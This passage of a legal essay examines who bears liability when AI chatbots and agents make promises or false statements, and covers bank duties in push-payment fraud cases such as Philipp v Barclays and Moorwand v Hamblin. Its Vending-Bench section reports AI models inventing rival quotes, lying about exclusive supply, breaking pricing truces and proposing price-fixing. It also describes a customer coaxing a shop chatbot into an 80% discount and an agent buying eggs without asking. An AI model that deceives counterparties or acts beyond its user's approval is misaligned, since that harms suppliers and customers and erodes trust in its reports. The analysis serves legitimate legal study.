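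An English court would probably have refused to enforce the chatbot's promise to Liang too. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the Court of Appeal made a company pay the £100 it had advertised to anyone who caught influenza after using its remedy. That company had written the advertisement itself and had announced that £1,000 was deposited in a bank to show it was serious. Liang had no comparable statement from the company behind the chatbot.

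### The 80% discount

A shop's own chatbot is a harder case. A Reddit post in February 2026 described a small British business whose chatbot had given a customer 80% off. No court has considered the dispute, and the post is the only evidence for it. In Hinojosa's retelling, the customer spent an hour persuading the chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it, until at 80% the chatbot produced a code. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer placed an order worth more than £8,000, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments box. The owner cancelled the order, returned the deposit and explained that the code was not valid.

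The customer would first have to show that there was a contract. In English law a shop's displayed price is usually only an invitation to make an offer. The customer's order is the offer, and the shop is free to refuse it. The customer would have to argue either that the chatbot's message was an offer, which the customer accepted by ordering, or that the shop accepted the order by taking the deposit. Since the checkout had rejected the code, taking the deposit looks more like acceptance of a full-price order.

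If the customer overcomes this obstacle and the court applies apparent authority by analogy, the first step of the test is satisfied because the shop put the chatbot forward as its representative. A customer might reasonably believe that a sales representative can give 10% off, and perhaps 20% on a large order. Few people would believe that one can give 80% off, and the shop's rejection of the code was a sign that something was wrong. The Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held in *East Asia Company v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo* (2019) that an outsider cannot rely on apparent authority after failing to make the inquiries that a reasonable person would have made. The customer here could have settled the question with a short email to the owner.

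If the court *treats the message as the shop's own act*, the chatbot's lack of authority is irrelevant. The court would instead ask whether a reasonable customer would have thought the shop meant it. The size of the discount, the hour of persuasion and the rejected code also count against the customer here, so the shop should win on either approach.

The choice of theory could still matter in a closer case, such as a 30% discount that the chatbot offered after one polite question. Under apparent authority, the customer must prove that they reasonably believed the chatbot had authority to offer the discount. If the message is treated as the shop's own, it binds the shop according to its ordinary meaning unless the shop proves that the customer knew or should have known it was a mistake.

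A customer who coaxes a promise out of a chatbot may still reasonably believe that the company authorised it. People haggle with human sellers, and a customer could honestly think that a shop had set its software to bargain. But seeing a chatbot change its answer repeatedly when pressed is a poor reason to think that the company approved the result. Hinojosa's argument that customers cannot tell authorised promises from unauthorised ones is much stronger for a customer who asked a simple question and believed the answer.

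In a 2026 Canadian dispute, the owner of a 2021 BMW asked a Toronto dealership about selling it back, and the dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", offered C$27,162.79. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026), Quinn had given the balance of the owner's car loan as the price the dealership would pay. The figure was plausible, and the owner had not coaxed Quinn into offering it. An employee soon withdrew the offer, but the dealership reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC called.

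Even this owner might have lost in court. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports that he countered with C$28,000, and that Quinn said this "sounds reasonable" and invited him to come in that afternoon to "lock in" the deal. A counteroffer normally cancels the original offer, and an appointment to lock in a deal suggests that it wasn't yet final. The car also needed major repairs, according to the used-car dealers' association UCDA in *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, so a dealer would normally want to inspect it before committing to a price.

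### Whose mistake, and whose knowledge?

A business that wants to get out of a contract its software made may argue that it made a mistake. In English and Singaporean law, a contract can be void if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew it. That rule is difficult to apply when no human was aware of the contract. The leading decision is *Quoine v B2C2*, from the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020.

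Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program written largely by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. He had given the program a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether, to be used when it lacked enough order data to calculate a proper price. The market rate was about 0.04. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut its exchange off from outside price data. Quoine's software then treated some traders' positions as short of collateral and automatically bought ether for them at B2C2's price, the only one available. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

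Quoine argued that the traders had bought by mistake and that B2C2 must have known. The majority of the court ruled against Quoine. It observed that the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time of writing the program until the trades took place. Boonen had set the fallback price to protect B2C2, and had not foreseen that anyone would trade at it by mistake. The majority also thought that the traders had been wrong about how the exchange would behave, not about the terms of a contract.

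Lord Mance, a retired British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have seen a fundamental error.

The British shop has an easier task in one respect, because its customer was human and a court could examine what that customer knew. But the majority's reasoning in *Quoine* could also hurt the shop. The owner mistakenly believed that the chatbot would not give large discounts, and like the traders' belief in that case, this was a belief about how a system would behave. The shop would do better to argue that no reasonable customer could have taken the message for a genuine offer.

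If the customer had sent an AI agent to haggle, there would have been no human knowledge on either side. The majority's method depends on a programmer who decided in advance what the program would do, and nobody decides a generative model's replies in advance. Lord Mance's question can be answered without identifying such a programmer, and it is close to the second condition in UNCITRAL's model law.

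### Engineering instead of agency law

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, think lawyers should look to software engineering rather than agency law to control AI agents. They find agency law useful as a list of things that can go wrong, such as agents exceeding their instructions, serving their own interests or misleading outsiders about whom they represent. But agency law deals with such failures through penalties, which don't deter software. They argue that software engineering can prevent many of these problems directly.

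Desai and Riedl's main example is the application programming interface (API), a fixed format through which one program can request an action from another. To buy a book, an AI agent has to send the seller's system the right details in the right form, and the seller's system then requests payment approval from the bank's system. Desai and Riedl imagine a historian who tells an AI agent to acquire a rare book but forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a copy that rival pricing programs have pushed up to $24 million (this happened to a book about flies on Amazon in 2011) and tries to buy it. The bank declines the payment because it exceeds the historian's credit limit, which protects the historian without relying on a human agent's sense of duty.

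One proposal is that developers, who already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, should add loyalty and disclosure to those aims. An AI agent told to spend no more than $450 on a record player might buy one for $350 when another shop sells the same model for $300, because the agent's developer earns a commission from the more expensive shop. The agent has followed its instructions, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

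This argument is persuasive about how to prevent losses, but much less so about who should bear them. The British shop had the kind of safeguard Desai and Riedl recommend, since its checkout refused the code, but a dispute arose anyway because the customer wanted the shop to keep the chatbot's promise. Technical limits also tend to catch extreme errors more easily than ordinary ones. A credit limit stops a $24 million purchase, but it did not stop OpenAI's Operator agent from spending $31.43 on a dozen eggs without asking the journalist testing it, an incident Desai and Riedl cite. Companies also install safeguards partly because they expect to pay for mistakes. As Hinojosa argues, a business that could disown its chatbot's promises would have less reason to improve the chatbot.

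Desai and Riedl oppose treating software as a legal agent partly because this could encourage companies to try to escape responsibility by blaming the software, as Air Canada did. Their position is compatible with treating a chatbot's output as the company's own act. Better engineering could make such cases easier to decide. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes an open standard that records the terms an AI agent has accepted before a purchase and stops riskier choices until a person approves them. A user who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it. The record could show a court which cancellation terms the agent accepted, but the court would still have to decide whether the user is bound by them.

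## Can there be fraud when no human meant to deceive?

Deceit, unlike contract, depends on what somebody actually thought. When the dealership's AI agent makes up a rival buyer to hurry a sale, the customer may lose as much as they would to a lying salesman. But *Derry v Peek* requires that somebody knew the statement was false or was indifferent to whether it was true, and perhaps nobody at the dealership had either state of mind.

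### Invented quotes in a simulated business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, has repeatedly seen the models mislead others for profit. In its main test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile. The model chooses its own methods.

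In a competitive version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. Opus 5 also broke 11 pricing truces with the other models, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six simulations. At one point it identified price fixing as a possible breach of American competition law, but it later proposed similar arrangements.

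The made-up quotes come closest to deceit. A human buyer who tells a supplier that a competitor has offered a lower price, when none has, is lying about a fact, and a supplier who cuts its price as a result has lost money. The website Claude World gives an example from a test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model got a 40% price cut after telling a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, when it had ordered from others.

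Deceptive behaviour varies between model versions. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using deceptive negotiating tactics, but that the tactics returned in Claude Fable 5, which told a supplier about a cheaper quote that did not exist. A firm that tests one model therefore cannot assume that the results will still hold after it upgrades.

No real supplier lost anything in these tests. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, and they may have treated it like a game in which bluffing is allowed. A handful of runs also cannot show how often an agent would mislead real customers. But such agents do deal with real customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines in company offices where AI agents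 chose the stock, prices and suppliers.

A company that now uses one of these models to negotiate would struggle to argue that an invented quote was unforeseeable. That helps a claimant in negligence, but deceit requires more than foreseeability.

### What the deployer knew

A firm is not reckless merely because it uses an AI model after reading that such models sometimes make things up. It may honestly believe what its AI agent tells customers, just as a newspaper's owner can believe what the paper reports while knowing that most issues contain a mistake.

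The position changes once the firm knows that its agent makes *a particular false claim*. If the dealership's manager has seen transcripts in which the agent invents rival buyers, the manager can no longer honestly believe such messages. Much the same is true of a manager who suspects the problem and chooses not to read the transcripts, because Lord Herschell treated deliberately avoiding the truth as a lack of honest belief.

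Under the UKJT's legal statement, as Freshfields quotes it, a reckless developer or user is liable only if they also intended someone to believe the false output. Slaughter and May instead summarise the test as making a person liable if they had "sufficient knowledge of the representation's parameters" and intended others to act on it, or if they were reckless about its truth. Read literally, this would make recklessness enough by itself. The passage Freshfields quotes is the better guide because it matches the established ingredients of deceit.

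The word "parameters" matters because, as A&O Shearman noted, no one needs to have reviewed the message itself. A manager who tells the agent to make buyers think that other people want the car has decided what the lie is, even if the agent chooses the words, but a manager who says only "clear the old stock" has not. An instruction to "create urgency" falls between these, and a court would probably ask what the manager expected the agent to say.

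The person who knows that a model tends to make things up may not be the person who legally counts as making the statement. A developer may have seen its model make up quotes in tests, but according to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to count as making a statement to the chatbot's users. The deployer is more likely to count as making it, but may never have seen the tests.

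### Borrowing a guilty mind

Knowledge can be divided in the same way inside one company. Suppose an engineer knows that the agent makes up rival buyers, a sales director has told it to close more deals, and the two have never spoken. Under *Armstrong v Strain*, a claimant cannot establish fraud by combining the engineer's knowledge with the director's instruction. This rule is fair to individuals, but it favours companies whose staff don't share information. Even if the law allowed knowledge to be combined, the claimant would still have to prove that somebody intended customers to act on the falsehood.

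Under criminal law's innocent-instrument rule, someone who sends an unsuspecting courier to deliver a forged invoice commits the fraud personally, although the courier did the act. The rule easily covers a fraudster who uses software to lie. But it only connects a guilty mind to an act that someone or something else carried out, so it does not apply if the person using the software had no guilty mind.

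The English offence of fraud by false representation is wider than deceit in one respect, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers a defendant who knew only that the statement *might* be untrue or misleading. A manager who knows that the agent sometimes makes up buyers could meet this knowledge requirement. The prosecution would still have to prove that the manager made the representation, acted dishonestly and intended to make a gain or cause a loss.

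### Intention in the design of a system

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that a company reveals its intentions in the systems it adopts and operates, so finding them doesn't require searching for one guilty employee. She calls this "systems intentionality". Two High Court of Australia judges used her work in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024).

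Productivity Partners ran an online college whose students paid with government loans. It recruited them through sales agents, who earned commission only if a student stayed enrolled past the date the debt arose. The college knew that some agents misled people and that others signed up people who could not do the course. As a safeguard, staff telephoned each applicant about two days after the application, when the agent was not there, to check that the applicant understood the debt. Staff also withdrew students who never took part and could not be reached.

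The agents complained and enrolments fell, so in September 2015 the college stopped withdrawing students and let the agents sit in on the calls. Enrolments rose from 1,316 in the previous ten months to 7,324 in just over three months. Among enrolments that lasted long enough to create a debt, the share in which the student never logged in rose from 28% to 87%.

The regulator accused the college of "unconscionable" conduct, which Australian consumer law forbids. The college lost at every stage, although it argued that it had never intended its agents to mislead anyone and pointed to its remaining precautions, such as training and a complaints register.

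Justice Gordon reasoned that companies "think" and act through systems, and that a court can infer what a company intends from what its system is designed to achieve. She listed evidence that could reveal this, including pay incentives, audit results and the default settings of automated programs. Justice Edelman agreed that a company can have an intention that no individual has. He said it can arise from a system built with the authority of the people in charge, including from "automated processes".

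He also limited what counts as intent in a way that matters for AI. A person intends a result only if they choose it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A fugitive who boards a plane to Manchester to escape pursuit intends to go to Manchester, even if they dislike the place. Foreseeing a result, even an inevitable one, is only evidence that a person chose it. In his view, the college had chosen to enrol unsuitable and misled students as a means of raising revenue.

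On this reasoning, a court would ask whether misleading customers was part of how the system made money. If the dealership rewards its agent for completed sales, sees that those sales depend on the made-up buyers, and changes nothing, it has adopted the falsehood as a means of selling. If the agent sometimes gives the wrong opening hours, the firm gains nothing and has not chosen to mislead anyone, even if it knew that mistakes would happen.

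In an email to other lawyers, *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, Bant (2024) argues that the two judges' reasoning could apply across civil and criminal law. The theory is her own, so she is not neutral. Justice Steward adopted Justice Gordon's reasons, but Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot, with whom Justice Gleeson agreed on this point, held that the statute did not require the college to intend the misconduct. The college's managers also knew about the risks, so the court did not have to decide what happens when nobody knows. An English judge applying the theory to deceit would have to explain why *Armstrong v Strain* did not prevent this.

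### Judging AI by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose to stop looking for a guilty mind. They observe that AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a rule that depends on intention could leave the people who use them free of liability. They recommend two techniques that the law already uses for companies and other artificial persons:

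- **Ascribed intention.** Where necessary, the law would presume that an AI program intends "the reasonable and foreseeable consequences" of its actions.
- **Reasonable care.** Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and deploy an AI program would have to take reasonable care.

Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on their view that courts consider what a defendant was thinking in order to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making threats understood how the words would come across, partly because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of making a mistake. An AI program has no freedom to protect, and fear of prosecution does not silence it. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing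 a human agent with a program.

The weakness is that liability falls on people and companies rather than on the program, and it can deter them from useful activity. Requiring reasonable care of them is a modest demand, but under *ascribed intention*, a firm could be found to have committed fraud even if it had tested its agent carefully and believed it to be honest.

*Reasonable care* has the opposite problem, because it turns fraud into negligence. A victim of deceit can recover even unforeseeable losses, and in England the defendant cannot reduce the damages by arguing that the victim should have checked. American courts can add punitive damages. A finding of fraud also damages a company's reputation in a way that a finding of carelessness does not. If every false statement by an AI agent counted as negligence, a firm that exploited those statements would face the same judgment as one that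 tested its agent badly.

Ayres and Balkin partly avoid this problem by still judging people by their own state of mind. In defamation, they say, someone who prompts an AI for damaging material about a public figure, whether or not it is true, acts with "actual malice", the American test of knowing or reckless falsehood. A firm that told its agent to say whatever sells would presumably be treated as harshly. So their proposal works best as a minimum standard for cases where no human knew of the falsehood, with a claim for deceit still available when someone did.

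*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. It draws on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. These factors could help a court distinguish a tactic from a random error, but they would not settle whether the firm that deployed the agent was dishonest.

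### The warranty that did not exist

A hypothetical British retailer sells consumers a robot lawnmower for £500, with a one-year warranty. Its AI sales agent handles 50,000 chats and promises free repairs for five years in 1,000 of them, or 2%. Halfway through, the head of online sales reads a test report that gives the 2% figure, and leaves the agent running.

In each half, 500 customers receive the false promise and 100 of them buy because of it. The mower is worth only £430 without the longer warranty, so each buyer has paid £70 too much. Later, for unrelated reasons, the manufacturer closes the online service the mowers depend on, which makes them worthless. The buyers discover only then that the warranty was false. Each has now lost £500, ignoring the use they had from the mower.

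| Claim | 100 buyers before the report | 100 buyers after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | Nothing, unless managers had suspected the problem and avoided finding out | £50,000, if the court finds recklessness |
| Negligent misrepresentation | £7,000 if reasonable testing would have caught the fault, otherwise nothing | £7,000 |
| Misrepresentation Act 1967 | £7,000 or possibly £50,000, unless the retailer proves reasonable grounds for believing the promise | £7,000 or possibly £50,000 |
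| Misleading-conduct statute | A possible fine and an order to compensate buyers, without proof of fault | The same, probably with a larger fine |

The figures for negligence are lower because a careless speaker normally pays only for the consequences of the statement being wrong, and a repair warranty would not have covered the closure of an online service. The higher figures under the 1967 Act depend on the disputed Court of Appeal ruling that applies the fraud measure to honest defendants. If that ruling stands, buyers in England may not need to prove deceit to recover their full losses. A supplier that cut its price because of a made-up quote could also try to claim under the 1967 Act, although the consumer statute would not protect the supplier.

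The claim in deceit after the report is strong but not certain. The retailer would argue that it never wanted the false promises, that 98% of the chats were free of them, and that foreseeing an error is different from intending it. But a claimant can rely on recklessness, without proving that the retailer wanted the falsehood. Suppose a shopkeeper knows that one leaflet in fifty promises a warranty that does not exist, and hands out the whole pile without checking. A customer who gets a bad leaflet could fairly say that the shopkeeper did not care whether it was true. The shopkeeper also handed out the leaflets so that customers would rely on them.

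Ayres and Balkin draw another argument from American law, citing the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, under which a person who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain counts as having intended it. Nobody could predict which customers would receive the false promise, but over 25,000 chats, hundreds were almost certain to receive it. Justice Edelman would treat that certainty only as evidence of intention.

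The retailer's response to the report could decide the case. If the head of sales ordered a repair that day and put a notice on the payment page that the warranty lasts one year, the buyers would find it hard to prove indifference. If only a junior tester read the report and told nobody, they would face the problem of divided knowledge again.

In England, a firm gains little under these rules by not testing its AI, even though a firm that never tests never learns of the lie. Failure to test is good evidence of negligence, and it makes reasonable grounds under the 1967 Act harder for the firm to prove. An email in which a manager cancels a test for fear of the result would be good evidence of recklessness.

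The head of online sales might be personally liable too, depending on what they knew. In the Australian case *Yorke v Lucas* (1985), a company misled a buyer about a business's turnover, but its managing director was not liable as an accessory because he had passed on the figures without knowing they were false. In *Productivity Partners*, a senior manager, Blake Wills, was liable. He had seen an audit of a partner's online campus that lacked safeguards like the college's, where 85% of the students who incurred debts had never opened the course. The High Court of Australia held that he therefore knew what would happen when the college removed its own safeguards, and that he did not need to know that a court would call the conduct unconscionable.

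## Do English courts make a bank repay a customer who was tricked into paying?

A court can easily find that someone who clones a voice in order to steal has a guilty mind, but the fraudster has usually disappeared with the money. Victims often sue their bank instead, because it is easy to find and can afford to pay. Whether they succeed depends mainly on who gave the payment order.

### Authorised and unauthorised payments

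If a thief steals a customer's login details and empties the account, the payments are unauthorised, because the customer never agreed to them. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, the bank must normally refund them by the end of the business day after it learns of them. If the thief instead persuades the customer to send the money, the payment is authorised. Banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, and the Regulations do not entitle its victims to a refund.

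A customer who was tricked into paying and one whose payment order was forged may be equally innocent and lose the same amount. The law treats them differently because, since *Foley v Hill* (1848), English courts have treated money in an account as a debt that the bank owes the customer. A payment reduces that debt only if the customer ordered it. If a bank pays £4,000 to a forger from an account holding £10,000, it still owes the customer £10,000. If the customer ordered the payment because of a lie, the bank owes only £6,000.

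### Mrs Philipp's £700,000

The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). In February 2018 a caller told Dr Robin Philipp that he worked for the Financial Conduct Authority and was investigating a fraud at HSBC and at Tilney, the firm that held much of Dr Philipp's savings. He persuaded Dr Philipp and his wife, Fiona, that they had to move their money to "safe accounts". A police officer warned the couple about the fraud, but they refused to cooperate with her. The caller made his calls appear to come from the National Crime Agency and, once, from the officer's mobile phone.

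Dr Philipp moved £950,000 from Tilney into his wife's account at Barclays. On 10 March Mrs Philipp went to a branch with him and ordered a transfer of £400,000 to a company in the United Arab Emirates. Three days later she sent £300,000 to another company there. Dr Philipp falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the first company before. Barclays telephoned Mrs Philipp before each transfer, and she confirmed it.

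The police alerted Barclays on 16 March, and the bank froze the account. The Philipps then tried to send another £250,000 and invented an urgent contract to persuade the bank to unfreeze the account. They did not accept that they had been deceived until the police visited a third time, on 26 March, by which time they had lost most of their life savings.

Mrs Philipp argued that Barclays should not have carried out her orders when it had good reason to suspect fraud. She relied on *Barclays Bank v Quincecare* (1988), in which a company had borrowed money to buy four chemist's shops. Its chairman stole the money by having the bank send it to solicitors, who forwarded it to an account in the United States. Mr Justice Steyn held that a bank must not carry out an order while it has reasonable grounds for believing that the order is an attempt to misappropriate the customer's money, a rule lawyers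 call the Quincecare duty. He found that Barclays had no such grounds in that case.

Barclays asked the courts to dismiss Mrs Philipp's claim without a trial. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal reversed it in March 2022. CMS's *Court of Appeal decides that in principle banks can be liable* (2022) explains that earlier claims had all involved an order from the customer's agent. The Court of Appeal saw no reason in principle to limit the bank's duty to those cases. A bank must take reasonable care in carrying out orders, and a careful banker might hesitate if the signs of fraud were strong enough, whoever gave the order.

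Barclays argued that banks could not examine the enormous number of payments they handle. According to RPC's *Court of Appeal holds that Quincecare duty can arise in principle*, the court answered that the duty depends on ordinary banking practice. A ruling about Mrs Philipp's transfers would not require banks to investigate millions of small automated ones.

### Why a dishonest agent is different

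In July 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Mrs Philipp's main claim. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, thought that Steyn had reached the right result in *Quincecare* for the wrong reason. Steyn had assumed that the chairman's order was valid, so the bank seemed to have conflicting duties to obey the order and to be careful. He settled the conflict by weighing the convenience of banking against the prevention of fraud.

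Lord Leggatt found no conflict, because the chairman's order did not count as the company's order. A person who appoints an agent gives them authority to act honestly in the principal's interests, not to rob the principal. He illustrated this with the case of Lord Terrington, a solicitor whose client, Sir Harold Reckitt, had given him power to sign cheques "without restriction". Terrington used one of the cheques to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. In 1929 the House of Lords held that the power did not cover this, because it was implausible that Reckitt had agreed to sacrifice his own interests in this way.

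A bank can usually rely on a dishonest agent's apparent authority, because the customer has told the bank to take orders from that person. But the bank loses this protection if it made no inquiries when a reasonable banker would have. It then has to restore the money to the account, and the customer does not have to prove that an inquiry would have uncovered the fraud.

Mrs Philipp could not use this rule because she had given the orders herself, so Barclays had no agent's authority to check. A bank's duty of care applies only where the order is unclear, its validity is in doubt, or the bank has a choice about how to carry it out. None of these conditions applied, because Mrs Philipp was the account holder and had given clear orders in person and confirmed them by telephone.

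Her lawyers replied that she had not truly intended to send money to criminals. Lord Leggatt answered that an intention is still real when it rests on a mistaken belief, even one caused by someone else's lie. A person who catches an early train because a colleague lied about the timetable still meant to catch it. Deception gives the victim a right to undo the transaction with the fraudster, but not with an innocent bank.

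The rule applies equally to individuals and companies. An elderly man whose nephew is authorised to run his account has the same protection as a company with a dishonest chairman. He is not protected if the nephew tricks him into making the transfer himself.

The judgment is less convincing on Barclays' standard terms, which allowed the bank to refuse a payment that it reasonably thought was connected to fraud, including deception of the customer. Lord Leggatt said that this right did not create a duty to refuse. But he also said that a bank must take care wherever its contract leaves it a choice, and this term seems to give it one. Mrs Philipp could therefore have argued that Barclays had to use the right with reasonable care. The best answer to that argument is probably that such a term exists to protect the bank, and that the same document warned customers that they were unlikely to get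 their money back if somebody cheated them.

Lord Leggatt left room for an exception when the bank has important information that the customer lacks. If the police tell a bank that a payment is the result of fraud, the bank may have to alert the customer and ask whether to go ahead. The exception did not help Mrs Philipp, because she already knew the size and destination of the transfers. A customer might have a stronger claim if the bank knew that other victims had reported the receiving account. The court did not decide the exact test for this exception.

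The judges accepted that APP fraud was a growing social problem, but held that Parliament and regulators should decide whether banks ought to share the losses. A refund scheme was already planned, though it would not have covered transfers abroad like Mrs Philipp's.

### Asking for the money back

The Supreme Court let one part of Mrs Philipp's claim continue. She told Barclays about the fraud on 27 March 2018, but Barclays did not try to recall the money until 31 May. She could argue that the bank had a duty, which lawyers call a retrieval duty, to ask for her instructions and act sooner. Lord Leggatt thought the chance of recovering anything from the Emirates was slim, but he would not rule it out without evidence.

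The bank's duty could not have begun before 27 March, because until then Mrs Philipp still wanted the payments to stand. The longer a customer believes the fraudster's lie, therefore, the later the bank's duty begins and the more time the fraudster has to move the money.

Dawn Barclay-Ross relied on the same idea against Starling Bank in 2025. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *High Court Finds "Retrieval Duty" Arguable Against Sending Bank* (2025) says she sent a series of dollar payments to an account in the United States and urged Starling several times to hurry. About a month after the first payment, she told the bank that the recipient was "fake". Starling asked the American bank to return the money and got no reply. Barclay-Ross, who had no lawyer, sued for £120,000, although the payments she complained of came to £54,898.31.

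The High Court struck out her claim for distress and the parts of her claim that relied on a voluntary banking code and a regulator's general principles. It gave her 28 days to rewrite the claim that Starling had been careless in trying to get the money back. The court held only that a retrieval duty was arguable, not that one exists. The Court of Appeal has given permission for an appeal.

Even if the duty exists, the damages may be small. A customer can claim only for the lost chance of recovery, and must show that the chance was real and substantial. If a prompt request would have had a 20% chance of recovering £50,000, the claim would be worth about £10,000. By contrast, a bank that wrongly obeyed a dishonest agent has to restore the whole payment.

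### Suing through the fraudster's company

A victim may also try to sue the receiving bank, since it gave the fraudster an account, but the victim is usually not its customer. In *Santander UK Plc v CCP Graduate School Limited* (2025), a victim argued in the High Court that the receiving bank should have tried to retrieve the money. Mrs Justice Eady rejected the claim because a bank owes no such duty to somebody with whom it has no contract, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *High Court on appeal rejects novel 'retrieval duty' on a recipient bank*.

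Gareth and Marilyn Hamblin found a way around this obstacle, which the Court of Appeal considered in July 2026 in *Moorwand Ltd v Gareth Anthony Hamblin & Ors*. In 2017 a fraudster stole John Stanfield's identity and used it to set up a company, RND Global. The company opened accounts with Moorwand, an electronic money firm. A Moorwand employee wrote that a utility bill supplied with the application "looks fake", but there is no evidence that anyone asked for another.

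The fraudster then offered the Hamblins an automated currency-trading scheme, and they paid £160,000 into RND's account. Within ten days, most of the money had gone on Bitcoin and other payments, including £34,500 to a luxury watch dealer.

The Hamblins could not sue Moorwand themselves, so they had RND, which had been dissolved, restored to the companies register, and then they sued on its behalf. They argued that RND held their money on trust for them, and that the fraudster was a dishonest agent who had robbed RND by spending it. *Philipp* had made a deceived payer's claim almost hopeless, but this argument made the case about a dishonest agent instead. Under this approach, a court also could not reduce the award for the Hamblins' carelessness, and the trust would apparently have put them ahead of RND's other creditors.

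They still had to show that Moorwand had been put on inquiry, meaning that it had reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody was defrauding RND. The trial judge found that it had no such grounds. In 2025 the High Court disagreed and ordered Moorwand to put £160,000 back into the account. The Court of Appeal restored the trial judge's decision because the evidence allowed it and the judge had made no error of law. Lord Justice Foxton said that he would also have had no basis for overturning the High Court judge's finding if that judge had been deciding the question afresh.

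An expert witness thought the payments should have made Moorwand suspect money laundering, but not theft from RND. This is a serious weakness in the Hamblins' approach, because signs that a company is crooked are not necessarily signs that somebody is stealing from it, and only signs of theft from the company trigger the duty. The court did accept that a firm's failings when it opens an account can be relevant to what it should have suspected later.

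Simmons & Simmons' *Court of Appeal reinstates decision of no breach of Quincecare duty* concludes that other victims could use the same method if they have stronger evidence. They would need to be rich or well insured, since the parties spent roughly £1 million on a dispute over £160,000, as Solicitors Journal's *Moorwand v Hamblin* reports. The method also works only if the director of a company that exists solely to commit fraud can be said to defraud it by emptying its account, which the court did not decide.

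Moorwand also argued on appeal that computers had made the payments automatically. The court refused to consider how the duty applies when no human handles an order, because nobody had raised the point at trial or proved how Moorwand's system worked. In *Quincecare*, bank staff took the order by telephone and could have noticed something odd. Most payments now pass through software, so a court will eventually have to decide whether a bank must monitor these payments for fraud, and whether an alert that no employee reads puts the bank on inquiry.

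### One cloned voice, three calls

Suppose a fraudster has software that can clone any voice from a short recording, and uses it to steal £50,000.

In one version, the software imitates a customer, Helen, and calls her bank, which believes the voice and sends the money. Helen did not order the payment, so it is unauthorised and the bank must normally refund her, even if the imitation was perfect. The bank might argue that Helen had agreed to approve payments by voice recognition and that the caller passed the test. In *Moorwand*, the High Court described the rules on authorisation as "purely mechanical", which gives this argument some support. But the regulations require the customer's consent as well as the agreed procedure, and Helen never consented. *Moorwand* also differs because the fraudster there was the person who had agreed the procedure.

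If the software instead calls Helen and imitates a bank employee, she may send the £50,000 to a "safe account" herself. She is then in Mrs Philipp's position, and her bank does not have to repay her unless the newer refund rules apply. But if the software persuades Helen to read out a passcode and the fraudster uses it to make the transfer, she has not authorised the payment. The bank would have to refund her unless it could show, for example, that she was grossly negligent in protecting the passcode.

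A fraudster could also use the voice to imitate a finance director and call an employee. This happened on a much larger scale to Arup, a British engineering firm, in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer, asking for a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million). Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim.

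The Quincecare duty does not normally help a company whose employee is tricked into paying, because the employee, who is the company's agent, is honest. An employee who has power to make transfers, and believes that the director wants this one, is acting in good faith for the company and normally has authority, so the company has authorised the payment. Hong Kong's highest court takes a similar view. Lord Sumption, sitting there in 2023, reasoned that a bank cannot be in breach of its duty for doing what its customer authorised it to do, and Lord Leggatt quoted that passage in *Philipp*.

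A company might have a better argument if its rules required the real director to approve any transfer above £10,000. The employee would then have lacked actual authority to send £50,000, because the director had not approved it. But the bank could still rely on the employee's apparent authority unless something about the order should have made it check. The bank would struggle to do so if it had agreed to call the director about large transfers and failed to, but probably not if it knew nothing of the company's internal limit.

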